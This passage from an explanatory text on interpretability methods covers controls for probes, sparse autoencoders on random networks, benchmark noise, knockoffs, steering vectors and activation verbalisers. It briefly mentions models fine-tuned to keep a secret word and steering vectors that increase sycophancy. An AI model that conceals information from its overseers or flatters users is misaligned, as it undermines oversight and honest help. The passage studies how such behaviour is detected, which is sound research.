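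For the sentiment probe, the simplest way to separate the two explanations is to train on emptied prompts about some films and test on emptied prompts about others, with the websites balanced between positive and negative reviews. Memorized titles would not help the probe with new films, but it could still succeed if the model encodes which films people liked. The researcher should repeat the test with an untrained network, which has learned nothing about films. If a probe on that network also does better than chance, the titles themselves must contain clues, such as numbers that mark sequels.

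Success on new films would show that the model represents their reputations, but a reputation isn't quite the same as an expected sentiment. A second experiment could test this:

1. Train the probe on complete prompts in which the titles and websites are unrelated to the sentiment, so that it has to learn from the reviews.
2. Without retraining it, apply the probe to emptied prompts with the original titles.
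3. Add a sentence that reverses the expectation, such as "Everyone walked out before the end", and check whether the probe's output changes.

If the probe predicts the labels in step 2, the titles alone must shift the activations in the same direction as real reviews do. This is hard to explain as memorization, because the probe could not have learned which titles go with which labels. Step 3 checks that the direction follows the expectation and not some other property of famous titles. The added sentence should avoid words that were common in the training reviews, or the probe might respond to those words.

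A failure in step 2 would be harder to interpret, because the model may have no expectation or may represent expected and actual sentiment in different directions. Training a new probe on the emptied prompts would find a separate direction, but the researcher would then have to rule out memorization again.

Even a real expectation wouldn't support the original claim. If the researcher says that the layer represents the sentiment of the review, the probe's accuracy should still be compared with the 65% from emptied prompts, because those prompts contained no review. Similarly, with the factual prompts, a model may expect an unnamed person to have been born in London, but that doesn't show that it knows where Marie Curie was born.

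## Testing dictionary features with random comparisons

A probe tests for a property the researcher chose beforehand, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features, often tens of thousands, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to. This makes it easy to find meaning that isn't there, or meaning that comes from the text and not from the network. Researchers have checked for both problems by training SAEs on networks with random weights and by making parts of the SAE random.

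### How an SAE produces features

An SAE approximates an activation *h* by the sum described earlier, *ĥ = c + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …*, and it computes each strength from the activation:

*zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·h + bⱼ)*

The weights *eⱼ* and constants *bⱼ* make up the encoder, and the directions *Dⱼ* make up the decoder. Training adjusts both to reduce a loss:

*loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)*

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Many newer SAEs drop the second term. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each activation, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest ones across a whole batch, so some tokens get more features than others.

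The loss doesn't depend on whether a feature means anything, so researchers need other evidence that it does.

| Evidence | What researchers do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Measure how much of the activations' variance the SAE reproduces | Many different dictionaries can reproduce the same vectors |
| Readable examples | Read the texts on which the feature fires most strongly | A feature that fires on one word always looks tidy |
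| Automated description scores | Have one language model describe the feature and another predict from the description where it fires | The simplest features are the easiest to predict |
| Probing | Check whether one or a few features predict a concept | Among tens of thousands of features, some will match by luck |
| Editing | Change some features and see whether the model's answer changes as intended | Changing enough features can move an activation in almost any direction |

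### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia family of language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the same model before any training
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
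- a model with random weights that kept the trained word embeddings
- the trained model with noise in place of its word embeddings

For the last version, the researchers drew new noise every time a word appeared, so no word entered the network as the same vector twice. This is a null input because the network is intact but receives no information about the text.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features sampled from each sparse autoencoder, using the texts on which each feature fired most strongly. The model was then given texts with certain tokens marked, and it judged from the description alone whether the feature had fired on those tokens.

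In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction measures showed a broadly similar pattern, with the random networks closer to the trained one than to the noise version.

The noise version shows that the describing model can't get a high score for just any set of features. The random networks must therefore have preserved some real structure, which probably comes from the text. Suppose a word's embedding is a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary, *s₁D₁ + s₂D₂ + …*, with most of the strengths *s* at zero. A layer that multiplies it by a random matrix *W* produces *s₁(WD₁) + s₂(WD₂) + …*. The strengths stay the same when the directions change, so an SAE can still find features that fire on the same words.

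Real layers do more than multiply, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks. SAEs could still reconstruct the outputs with few active features. This was true to some extent even when the inputs were noise, which suggests that random layers may create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect is larger. But structure created from noise has no connection to particular words, so it is a poor explanation for the high description scores.

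### Features that fire on a single word

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured the entropy of the tokens each feature fired on. This entropy is 0 bits for a feature that fires only on "file" and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight different tokens. In trained networks, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way.

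Scores on the description test don't reflect this difference. "Fires on the word *file*" is about the easiest description to write and to check, so a dictionary full of single-word features will score very well. Commenters made the same point in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE …*. One noticed that all three example features from the random network were single-token features.

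The thread also quotes an earlier control by the AI company Anthropic, which in 2023 trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the SAE's features fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

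Single-token features are common in trained models too. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens could activate 76% of the features it examined. Such a feature correctly identifies a word in the activation, but it is poor evidence that the network has learned anything, and a high average score may come mostly from features like it. A fairer comparison would group features from the trained and random networks by entropy and compare their scores within each group.

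Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't show that SAEs fail to find learned features. They note that in chess, other researchers found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest this is because rare words in language tend to match particular concepts, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a fork, needn't be rare.

### Concepts that disappear without training

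Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, got nearly the opposite result with a method that doesn't use an SAE. They ignore the size of each number in an activation and look only at whether it is positive or negative. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they took up to 50 example words and scored every position in the vector:

*score = (1 + |p − q|) ÷ 2*

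Here *p* is the share of example words for which the number is positive, and *q* is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. If a number is positive for 80% of animal words and 20% of other words, its score is 0.8. A concept counted as detectable if its best score reached 0.75.

In trained Qwen and Gemma models, all 175 concepts were detectable, and in a trained Mistral model 168 of 171 were. With random weights, the numbers were 0, 0 and 11 out of 175. The researchers also searched for concepts without using labels, starting from 200 words in each random network. The three searches produced one group in total, containing "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

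The two results are compatible because the methods detect different things. A random network keeps "cat" and "dog" distinguishable, which is enough for an SAE to give each its own feature. But the network hasn't learned what the two words have in common, so no sign pattern marks out animals. An SAE can also use any direction, while the sign method reads only the fixed positions of the vector, where a random network is unlikely to represent a whole concept. Nalagatla and colleagues have therefore shown that their method passes the null network control, but not that SAE features do.

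### Freezing half of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- In a frozen-decoder SAE, the directions *Dⱼ* stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and constants learn.
- In a soft-frozen SAE, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
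- In a frozen-encoder SAE, the weights *eⱼ* stay random, so training can only adjust when each feature crosses its threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at a time. The frozen SAEs scored close to the trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automated descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The editing test replaces, for example, features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

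The probing and editing figures come from different frozen SAEs, however. The averages over three training runs for the BatchTopK design were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No frozen SAE matched the trained one on every measure. The SAE with a frozen decoder did well at probing and badly at editing, and the soft-frozen SAE did the reverse. Across several layers, models and designs, the trained SAE did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE was run only three times, so the comparisons that weren't significant are weak evidence that the trained and frozen SAEs performed equally well.

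The soft-frozen SAE is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction can be useful without reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a true feature, although Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of being that close to any particular one. Suppose *r* is the starting direction and *f* is a true feature at right angles to it. The vector 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* has length 1, keeps the required similarity of 0.8 to *r*, and has a similarity of 0.6 to *f*. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a direction can learn a great deal within this limit. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to *f*, the editing score fell only to 0.681.

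The frozen decoder is a weak control for description scores and probing, because both depend on when a feature fires, and that is determined by the encoder, which is still free to learn. Freezing the encoder instead makes the firing patterns random. This version scored lowest of the three on probing, and only about 30% of its features had description scores above 0.7. Even so, its probing score of 0.638 was well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, which readers could not have known from a report of 0.72 alone.

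### How small a difference the benchmarks can detect

Some of these gaps are close to the smallest differences that can be reliably measured. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard set of benchmarks five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed of the test. Chanin used the spread to estimate how far apart scores from two single runs must be for the difference to be reliable: 0.035 for probing with one feature, 0.016 for automated descriptions and 0.004 for editing.

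By that standard, a gap of 0.03 in probing could be noise, while the same gap in description scores probably isn't. These thresholds don't account for variation between training runs, which can be larger. In the results of Korznikov and colleagues, the editing scores of both the trained and soft-frozen SAEs varied by about 0.04 or 0.05 between runs, so the difference of 0.008 between the two kinds of SAE means very little.

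If a benchmark can't separate good SAEs from bad ones, random SAEs will score about as well as trained ones even when training has helped. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, for instance, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52 for editing, whether trained or frozen, so the test may not work at that layer. Chanin found two worse benchmarks, on which scores at some standard settings fell as the SAEs trained. At those settings, they would favour an untrained SAE. The most reliable measure in the audit was a larger probing test with 113 data sets, where a difference of 0.004 is enough to tell SAEs apart. Repeating the frozen comparisons on it would help to show whether the probing gap is real.

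Trained SAEs can also outperform random ones by a wide margin. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding items, for example in formal mathematics or between terms in different languages. As a control, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random one with the same number of features (131,072) and the same sparsity. They decided in advance how many comparisons the trained SAE had to win for their main claim to stand.

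The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On formal mathematics, the trained SAE led by 0.10 to 0.55. The random features did worse than the plain activations on every task, so sparsity alone did not help in this case.

### Recovering features that are known to exist

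The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The researchers trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features, and counted how many of the true directions had a close match in each SAE's dictionary.

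In the first version, every direction was equally common. Three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 directions, with BatchTopK finding only 3. The TopK SAE found 99.9% of them.

In the second version, some directions were thousands of times as common as others, which is closer to what researchers find in language models. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but the same three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, while TopK recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common directions.

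This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply a correct dictionary. TopK's success in the first version is a positive control, because it shows that the data contained enough information to recover nearly everything. On Gemma's activations, however, TopK's frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs, so its success here isn't a good reason to trust it over them. The artificial directions also fired independently, whereas concepts in text tend to occur together, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models.

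### Knockoffs

Comparing whole dictionaries doesn't show which individual features to trust. A researcher who searches 30,000 features for ones that correlate with sentiment will find some that do so by chance, as in the dead salmon study. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each feature with a fake copy.

The copies have to meet two conditions. Swapping any features with their copies must leave the overall pattern of correlations and other statistics unchanged, and the copies must contain no information about the labels beyond what the real features contain. The researcher then trains one classifier on the real features and the copies together, and scores each feature by how much more weight it gets than its copy:

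*Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its copy|*

If a feature has nothing to add about the label, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its copy, so *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of useless features with scores above some threshold *t* should therefore be about the same as the number with scores below −*t*. This gives an estimate of the share of false discoveries:

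*estimated false share = (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t)*

For example, if 50 features score at least 0.3 and 4 score −0.3 or lower, the estimate is (4 + 1) ÷ 50, or 10%. The researcher picks the lowest threshold at which the estimate stays within a chosen limit. Adding 1 makes the limit hold even for small samples.

Enkhbayar tested an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than features, so the test used only 512 of the SAE's 32,768 features, those with the highest average strength. With a limit of 10%, the method selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

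Enkhbayar takes this to mean that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and the rest don't, but some of the rest may carry it too. If two features both fire on "boring", the classifier may give all the weight to one, and the other then looks useless even though it would predict sentiment well by itself. The 10% limit on the share of false discoveries is also an average over many repetitions, so a run with a single random seed can exceed it.

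The guarantee is even weaker for SAE features because Enkhbayar drew the copies from a bell-shaped distribution. SAE feature strengths are never negative and are usually zero, so the copies differ visibly from the originals and don't fully meet the first condition.

Even perfect knockoffs would control only for chance associations. A feature that fires on "boring" does predict negative reviews, so it would pass whether it came from a trained network or a random one. Running the same selection on an SAE from a random network would show how many of the 129 selected features come from the words alone.

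### The first token as a null input

Researchers can check individual features more directly with null inputs. They run the model on inputs that don't contain the concept, record how strongly each feature fires, and count only stronger responses as evidence of the concept. Published reports of this test seem scarce. The closest results come from research on the first token of a text.

The first position is in some ways a natural negative control. A language model that reads from left to right has no information at that position about the words that follow. Many models also put the same start token in front of every text, so the activation there is always identical.

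The first token is a very unusual position, however. Many models produce enormous activations there and at a few other tokens, as vision transformers do at some background patches. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the rescaling before each attention layer turns these activations into nearly constant vectors that retain little information specific to the token. Other positions then attend heavily to those tokens.

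Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined how massive activations affect SAEs. In the middle layers of ten language models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. In Llama, 62 features helped reconstruct that direction and fired almost exclusively at the start token. When they retrained the SAE from a different random initialization, only 3% of those features had a close match.

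An SAE can build one long vector in many ways. For example, one feature with the direction (1, 0) can reproduce the vector (10, 0). Two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reproduce it if each has a strength of about 8.3, because their second components cancel. TopK training does not penalize large strengths, so both solutions are equally good, and the random initialization determines which one the SAE learns.

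Such features can look very important. Deleting one of the pair leaves about (5, 6.7) or (5, −6.7), which is far from the original vector, so the language model's predictions get worse. In five of the ten models, Delisle and Tan ranked features by the damage from deleting them. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

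The long vectors also distort reconstruction scores. One SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but when the researchers excluded the dominant direction, it left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. When they trained SAEs without that direction and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models recurred.

### How SAE builders handle special tokens

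Some builders of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave out special tokens such as the start token. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs, excluded activations from start, end and padding tokens. *Llama Scope* (2024) excluded those from start and end tokens. Delisle and Tan report that another collection, Qwen Scope, dropped unusually long activations without specifying the cutoff, while OpenAI rescaled every activation for its GPT-2 SAEs. If the start token is kept, an SAE may use more features than necessary to represent it. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports using about ten features for this token, which ideally needs one.

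Leaving out the first position works for some models and not others. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along the dominant direction with and without it:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without any special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
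| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Running the model without a start token isn't a general solution either. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that this removed the enormous activations from Gemma 2 models but only shrank them in Gemma 3, and made every Gemma model worse at predicting text. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without a start token and excluded the first position, the dominant direction still accounted for 91% of the variance.

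The exclusions make padding and start tokens problematic as null inputs, because these tokens are off-distribution for an SAE that never processed them in training. Delisle and Tan tested a Qwen Scope SAE with and without the longest 0.8% of activations. It left 24% of the variance unexplained without them and 102% with them, a worse result than always predicting the average activation. If a feature in such an SAE fires on a start token, that is very little evidence of what the feature does in ordinary text.

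### Setting a threshold for each feature

The researcher has to compare how strongly a feature fires on null and real inputs, because listing the features that fire on a null input isn't enough. A TopK SAE with *k* = 64 will usually have about 64 active features for any activation, including one from a padding token, because it keeps the strongest features whether or not they are meaningful. Different null inputs also test different things.

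| Null input | What a strong response suggests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Padding or start tokens | The feature helps to reconstruct special positions | Many SAEs never processed these tokens in training |
| Random tokens | The feature responds to particular words, whatever the context | The model rarely processed such text in training |
| Ordinary text on other subjects | The feature is broader than its description | The concept may turn up in the text by chance |
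| Blank image, for vision models | The feature doesn't depend on the content of a picture | A plain image may put the model in an unusual state |

Ordinary text on other subjects is the best comparison for most claims about what a feature represents, because both the model and the SAE have processed plenty of it. Suppose a researcher thinks a feature represents bridges, runs the model on 100,000 tokens of recipes, and finds that the feature's strength is below 2 on 99% of them. A strength of 9 in a new text might then be evidence that the text mentions bridges, but a strength of 1.5 would not be.

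With a threshold that excludes 99% of null tokens, about ten tokens would still exceed it in a 1,000-token passage with no bridges in it, so a researcher who looks for any response at all needs a much stricter threshold. They should also set the threshold on one collection of recipes and check it on another, since a threshold fitted to one sample may not hold for the next.

Random tokens can then narrow down what the feature responds to. If it fires as strongly on "bridge" in a meaningless string of words as in an article about engineering, it is probably a single-token feature, and an SAE trained on a random network could have a similar one. Such an SAE is less likely to have a feature that also fires on "the span across the river" but not on those same words in random order.

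## Testing steering vectors and generated descriptions of activations

Researchers using steering or verbalisers insert a vector into a language model and read the text it generates. They can test either method by repeating the procedure with a vector that has no relevant content. If the output looks much the same, it didn't depend on what the original vector contained.

### Matching the random vector

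A random vector is a fair control for steering only if it changes the activations by as much as the steering vector does. Suppose the activations in some layer typically have a length of 100 and the steering vector has a length of 20. A random vector with a length of 2 would do almost nothing, so the steering vector would seem to have a special effect whatever its direction. A random vector with a length of 200 would probably turn the output into gibberish, which wouldn't test the effect of direction either. The random vector also has to be added to the same layer, because activations differ in length between layers and a change made in a later layer has fewer layers left to affect.

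In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) compared a steering vector for analogies with random vectors of the same length. To make the vector, Xu asked models to explain things either technically or with an analogy, then subtracted the average activation for the technical prompts from the average for the analogy prompts. Another language model scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for use of analogy, fluency and whether they answered the question. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, adding the vector to technical prompts raised the combined score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it at about 3.22.

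This shows that the direction mattered, but not necessarily for the reason the researcher thinks. Part of Xu's vector pointed towards the word "Imagine", which often introduces an analogy. That part made up about 10% of the vector's length and overwhelmed the output at high strengths, so Xu removed it. Comparison with random vectors could not have revealed the problem, because random vectors favour neither analogies nor the word "Imagine".

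### Steering towards a letter

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a more serious case in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. They used NormBank, a collection of situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. Four language models classified each situation by answering A for taboo, B for normal or C for expected. To make a vector from "taboo" to "expected", the researchers took pairs of situations with those labels and averaged the difference in activations just before the answer. They made vectors for the other two pairs of labels in the same way.

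Adding the vector should make a model favour "expected", but it might only make the model favour C, the letter that stood for that label. To test this, the researchers kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters to different labels. If A now means "expected", a vector for the concept should make the model favour A, while a vector for the letter should still make it favour C.

They measured the effect on the log-probabilities of the two answers, where the target is the answer that the vector should favour and the source is the one it should discourage:

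*effect = change in [log p(target) − log p(source)] with the steering vector − the same change with a random vector*

They averaged this over five random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. The results, averaged over the models and the three kinds of vector, were:

| Meaning of A, B and C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
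| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

An effect of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target answer against the source answer by about 100. The effect on the labels disappeared or reversed in three of the five new arrangements, while the effect on the original letters never fell below 3. If the vectors had represented the concepts, the last column would have stayed near 4.63.

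A researcher who had used only the original letters would have correctly found that the steering vector beat all the random ones by a wide margin. The vector does favour C far more than a random vector does, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that it favours "expected".

The vector probably encoded the letters because the researchers extracted it after the model processed the list of options. When they extracted a vector at the end of the situation, before the question and the letters, the effect on the original letters fell by 98%. The effect on the labels was also close to zero, so this vector didn't represent the concept well either.

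The effect of steering also depended on depth. The researchers scaled their vectors to the same length and steered at four depths. The effect on the letters, measured in probabilities, was 0.065 halfway through the models and 0.215 three-quarters of the way through. Matching a control vector's length to the steering vector's is therefore not enough if the two are added at different layers.

The bias towards letters varied between models and tasks. A larger test also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3. In that test, Qwen followed the labels more than the letters, while Llama, Mistral and Gemma followed the letters more. On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the labels in all five new arrangements. The Social Chemistry test used different layers and steering strengths, so the data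 may not be the only reason for the difference.

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues also extracted a vector under each of the six arrangements of the letters and averaged them, so that no letter went with any one label. The balanced vector had a smaller effect under the original arrangement, 1.26 compared with 4.62. But when the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the effect rose from 2.85 to 3.91. In Llama and Gemma, the balanced vector followed the labels more than the letters.

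A vector can also work on multiple-choice questions but not in free responses, or the reverse. The same study tested three published vectors on two Llama 2 models. A vector for refusal made the models choose the refusing option more often but didn't make them refuse more in free responses. A vector for sycophancy didn't increase sycophancy on the multiple-choice questions but clearly increased it in free responses.

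### Why one random vector is too few

The effect of a random vector depends on which vector is drawn. Gao and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the five random vectors separately, standardizing each effect by dividing it by its variation across examples. Under the original arrangement of letters, the standardized effect was between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever random vector they subtracted. When they swapped the meanings of A and C, the effect ranged from −0.17 to 0.18 and averaged zero, so a researcher using only one random vector could have reported a small effect in either direction.

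Five random vectors are enough to reveal this kind of instability but too few for a strict test because, as with shuffled labels, the number of draws limits how low the p-value can go. A steering vector that outperforms all five has a p-value of 1/6. To reach 5%, it would have to outperform every vector in a set of at least 19.

The results also show why random vectors drawn evenly from all directions are so easy to outperform. Gao and colleagues looked for the directions in each model that most affected the scores of the answer letters and found that 4 to 16 were enough. An evenly drawn vector in a space of about 4,000 dimensions has less than 0.5% of its squared length in those directions. The steering vectors had 15.4% there, and that part alone produced 96% of the effect on the letters.

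The researchers therefore drew ten more random vectors for each steering vector, based on how the activations varied, and split each random vector into a part along the sensitive directions and a part outside them. The overall change in the table measures how much steering changed the answer probabilities, regardless of direction.

| Vector | Effect on the original letters | Overall change |
|---|---|---|
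| Whole steering vector | 0.215 | 0.110 |
| Steering vector, sensitive part | 0.207 | 0.103 |
| Random vector, sensitive part | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Steering vector, remaining part | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Random vector, remaining part | −0.002 | 0.002 |

The random vectors drawn from within the sensitive directions changed the answers almost as much as the steering vector did, but their average effect on the original letters was close to zero, presumably because different vectors favoured different letters. A researcher who tested only one random vector might have found that it seemed to steer strongly towards C.

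### Steering on unrelated prompts

One control for a steering vector replaces it with a random vector and keeps the prompt the same. Another keeps the vector but uses a neutral prompt, one unrelated to the vector's concept. Suppose a vector for bridges makes a model mention bridges more often in an essay about engineering, and random vectors don't. The vector may have introduced the idea of a bridge, or it may only have strengthened an idea that was already there. If the vector also makes the model mention bridges in a soup recipe, the idea must have come from the vector. Recipes rarely mention bridges otherwise, so even a small increase is noticeable.

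The researcher has to decide in advance whether a steering vector should affect neutral prompts, given what it is claimed to represent. A vector for bridges should make the model mention bridges on any prompt. But if a vector is claimed to represent danger because it makes the model refuse dangerous requests, it should have no effect on a request for a recipe, and if the model refuses that too, the vector doesn't represent danger.

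To rule out that the analogy vector only simplifies the language, Xu tried it on creative-writing prompts that didn't invite analogies. The responses contained more analogies, grew from 49 to 57 tokens and stayed fluent, which suggests that the vector does add analogies.

Gangloff (2026) got a much weaker result with mathematical concepts in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*. Each vector was the average activation on texts about one concept, such as rings or metric spaces, minus the average over all the concepts. Gangloff added 53 of these vectors to two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, while the models answered 40 prompts unrelated to the concepts, such as "How many seconds are in a week?"

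Gangloff then ran the unsteered model on each finished text and measured how far its activations pointed along the concept vector. At moderate steering strength, this value moved in the expected direction for 48 of the 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 in the smaller one. If the vectors had no effect, about half would have done so by chance.

Steering barely changed the text. In the smaller model, the name of the concept appeared at most once per 10,000 words, with or without steering. Another language model compared steered texts with unsteered ones and rated them equally relevant to the concept in 95% to 98% of cases.

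Gangloff inserted sentences about a concept into unsteered texts as a positive control, to check that the judge could detect a difference. The judge detected even a single sentence that never named the concept, scoring these texts at +0.33, where 0 means no preference and 1 means that it always picked the altered text as more about the concept. Texts with unrelated sentences inserted scored about 0. The sentence about the concept moved the readout by 0.15 standard deviations. Steering moved it by 0.21, but the judge scored the steered texts between 0.00 and 0.01.

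The readout depends on the same vector as the steering, so it is weak evidence about content. But the readout came from an unsteered model, so the steered texts must have differed in some way that the vector detects, perhaps in style. The positive control shows that this difference wasn't the kind a sentence about the concept would produce.

Testing only on related texts would have made the vectors look better. When the smaller model was writing about a narrow concept, adding the vector for a broader concept that includes it (as rings include fields) raised the frequency of the broader concept's name from 0.51 to 0.69 per 100 words. Subtracting the vector made the texts less about the broader concept, with a judge score of −0.18. Random directions scored −0.11, so general disruption could explain more than half of that drop.

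Gangloff's explanation is that the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that makes a model write about it. For each concept, Gangloff estimated the direction that most raises the probability of the concept's name. The concept vectors were almost at right angles to these directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.01 to 0.02. They would therefore need 50 to 100 times the strength to raise that probability as much, and the models' output becomes incoherent long before that. For emotions, the average similarity was 0.06 in one model and 0.09 in the other, which may be why researchers have had more success steering with emotion vectors.

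Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, describe vectors in attention heads that detect a concept well but make the model express it less when added. They found such vectors in three models and developed a way to recognize them without generating text. Reversing the vectors' signs improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. A comparison with random vectors should therefore count decreases in the concept's expression as well as increases. Otherwise, it will class an inverted vector as a failure despite its strong effect.

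### How verbalisers work

*Activation oracles* are verbalisers that answer questions about the activations of another model, called the target model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt with a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they add one activation from the target model at each placeholder:

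*h′ = h + |h| × v ÷ |v|*

Here *h* is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and *v* is the activation from the target model. The formula scales *v* to the same length as *h*, so only the direction of *v* matters. The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples to answer questions about a chatbot's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict the words just before or after the text that the activations came from.

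They then applied the oracles to models fine-tuned to keep secrets. A Taboo model, for instance, gives hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, don't need questions or labelled answers. As Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, explain, they consist of two models. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Researchers train both to maximize a reward:

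*reward = −2 × (1 − cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction)*

The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and −2 for a vector at right angles to the original. A description must therefore carry information about the activation to earn a high reward, but invented details lower the reward only if they make the reconstruction worse.

### Descriptions without activations

A verbaliser is useful only if its descriptions contain something that the researcher couldn't have learned from the target model's input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this for Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model without further training, and latent interpretation tuning, the trained method that activation oracles build on. They asked factual questions, such as what a country's currency is. As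 a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, but no activations.

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Latent interpretation tuning | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average over six kinds of question, neither method was more accurate than the model without activations. Their accuracy on these questions is therefore no evidence that the verbalisers found anything beyond the input text, although they may still have used the activations.

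Li and colleagues also showed how a verbaliser could succeed without describing the target model's knowledge. They trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations of one layer, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model along with the question. The Llama model averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of question, the same as the trained verbaliser. A verbaliser could likewise recover the words "United States" from the activations and then use its own knowledge to answer "dollar".

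### Facts that only one model has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They fine-tuned the target model, but not the verbaliser, on these facts and used prompts that mentioned the people but not the answers.

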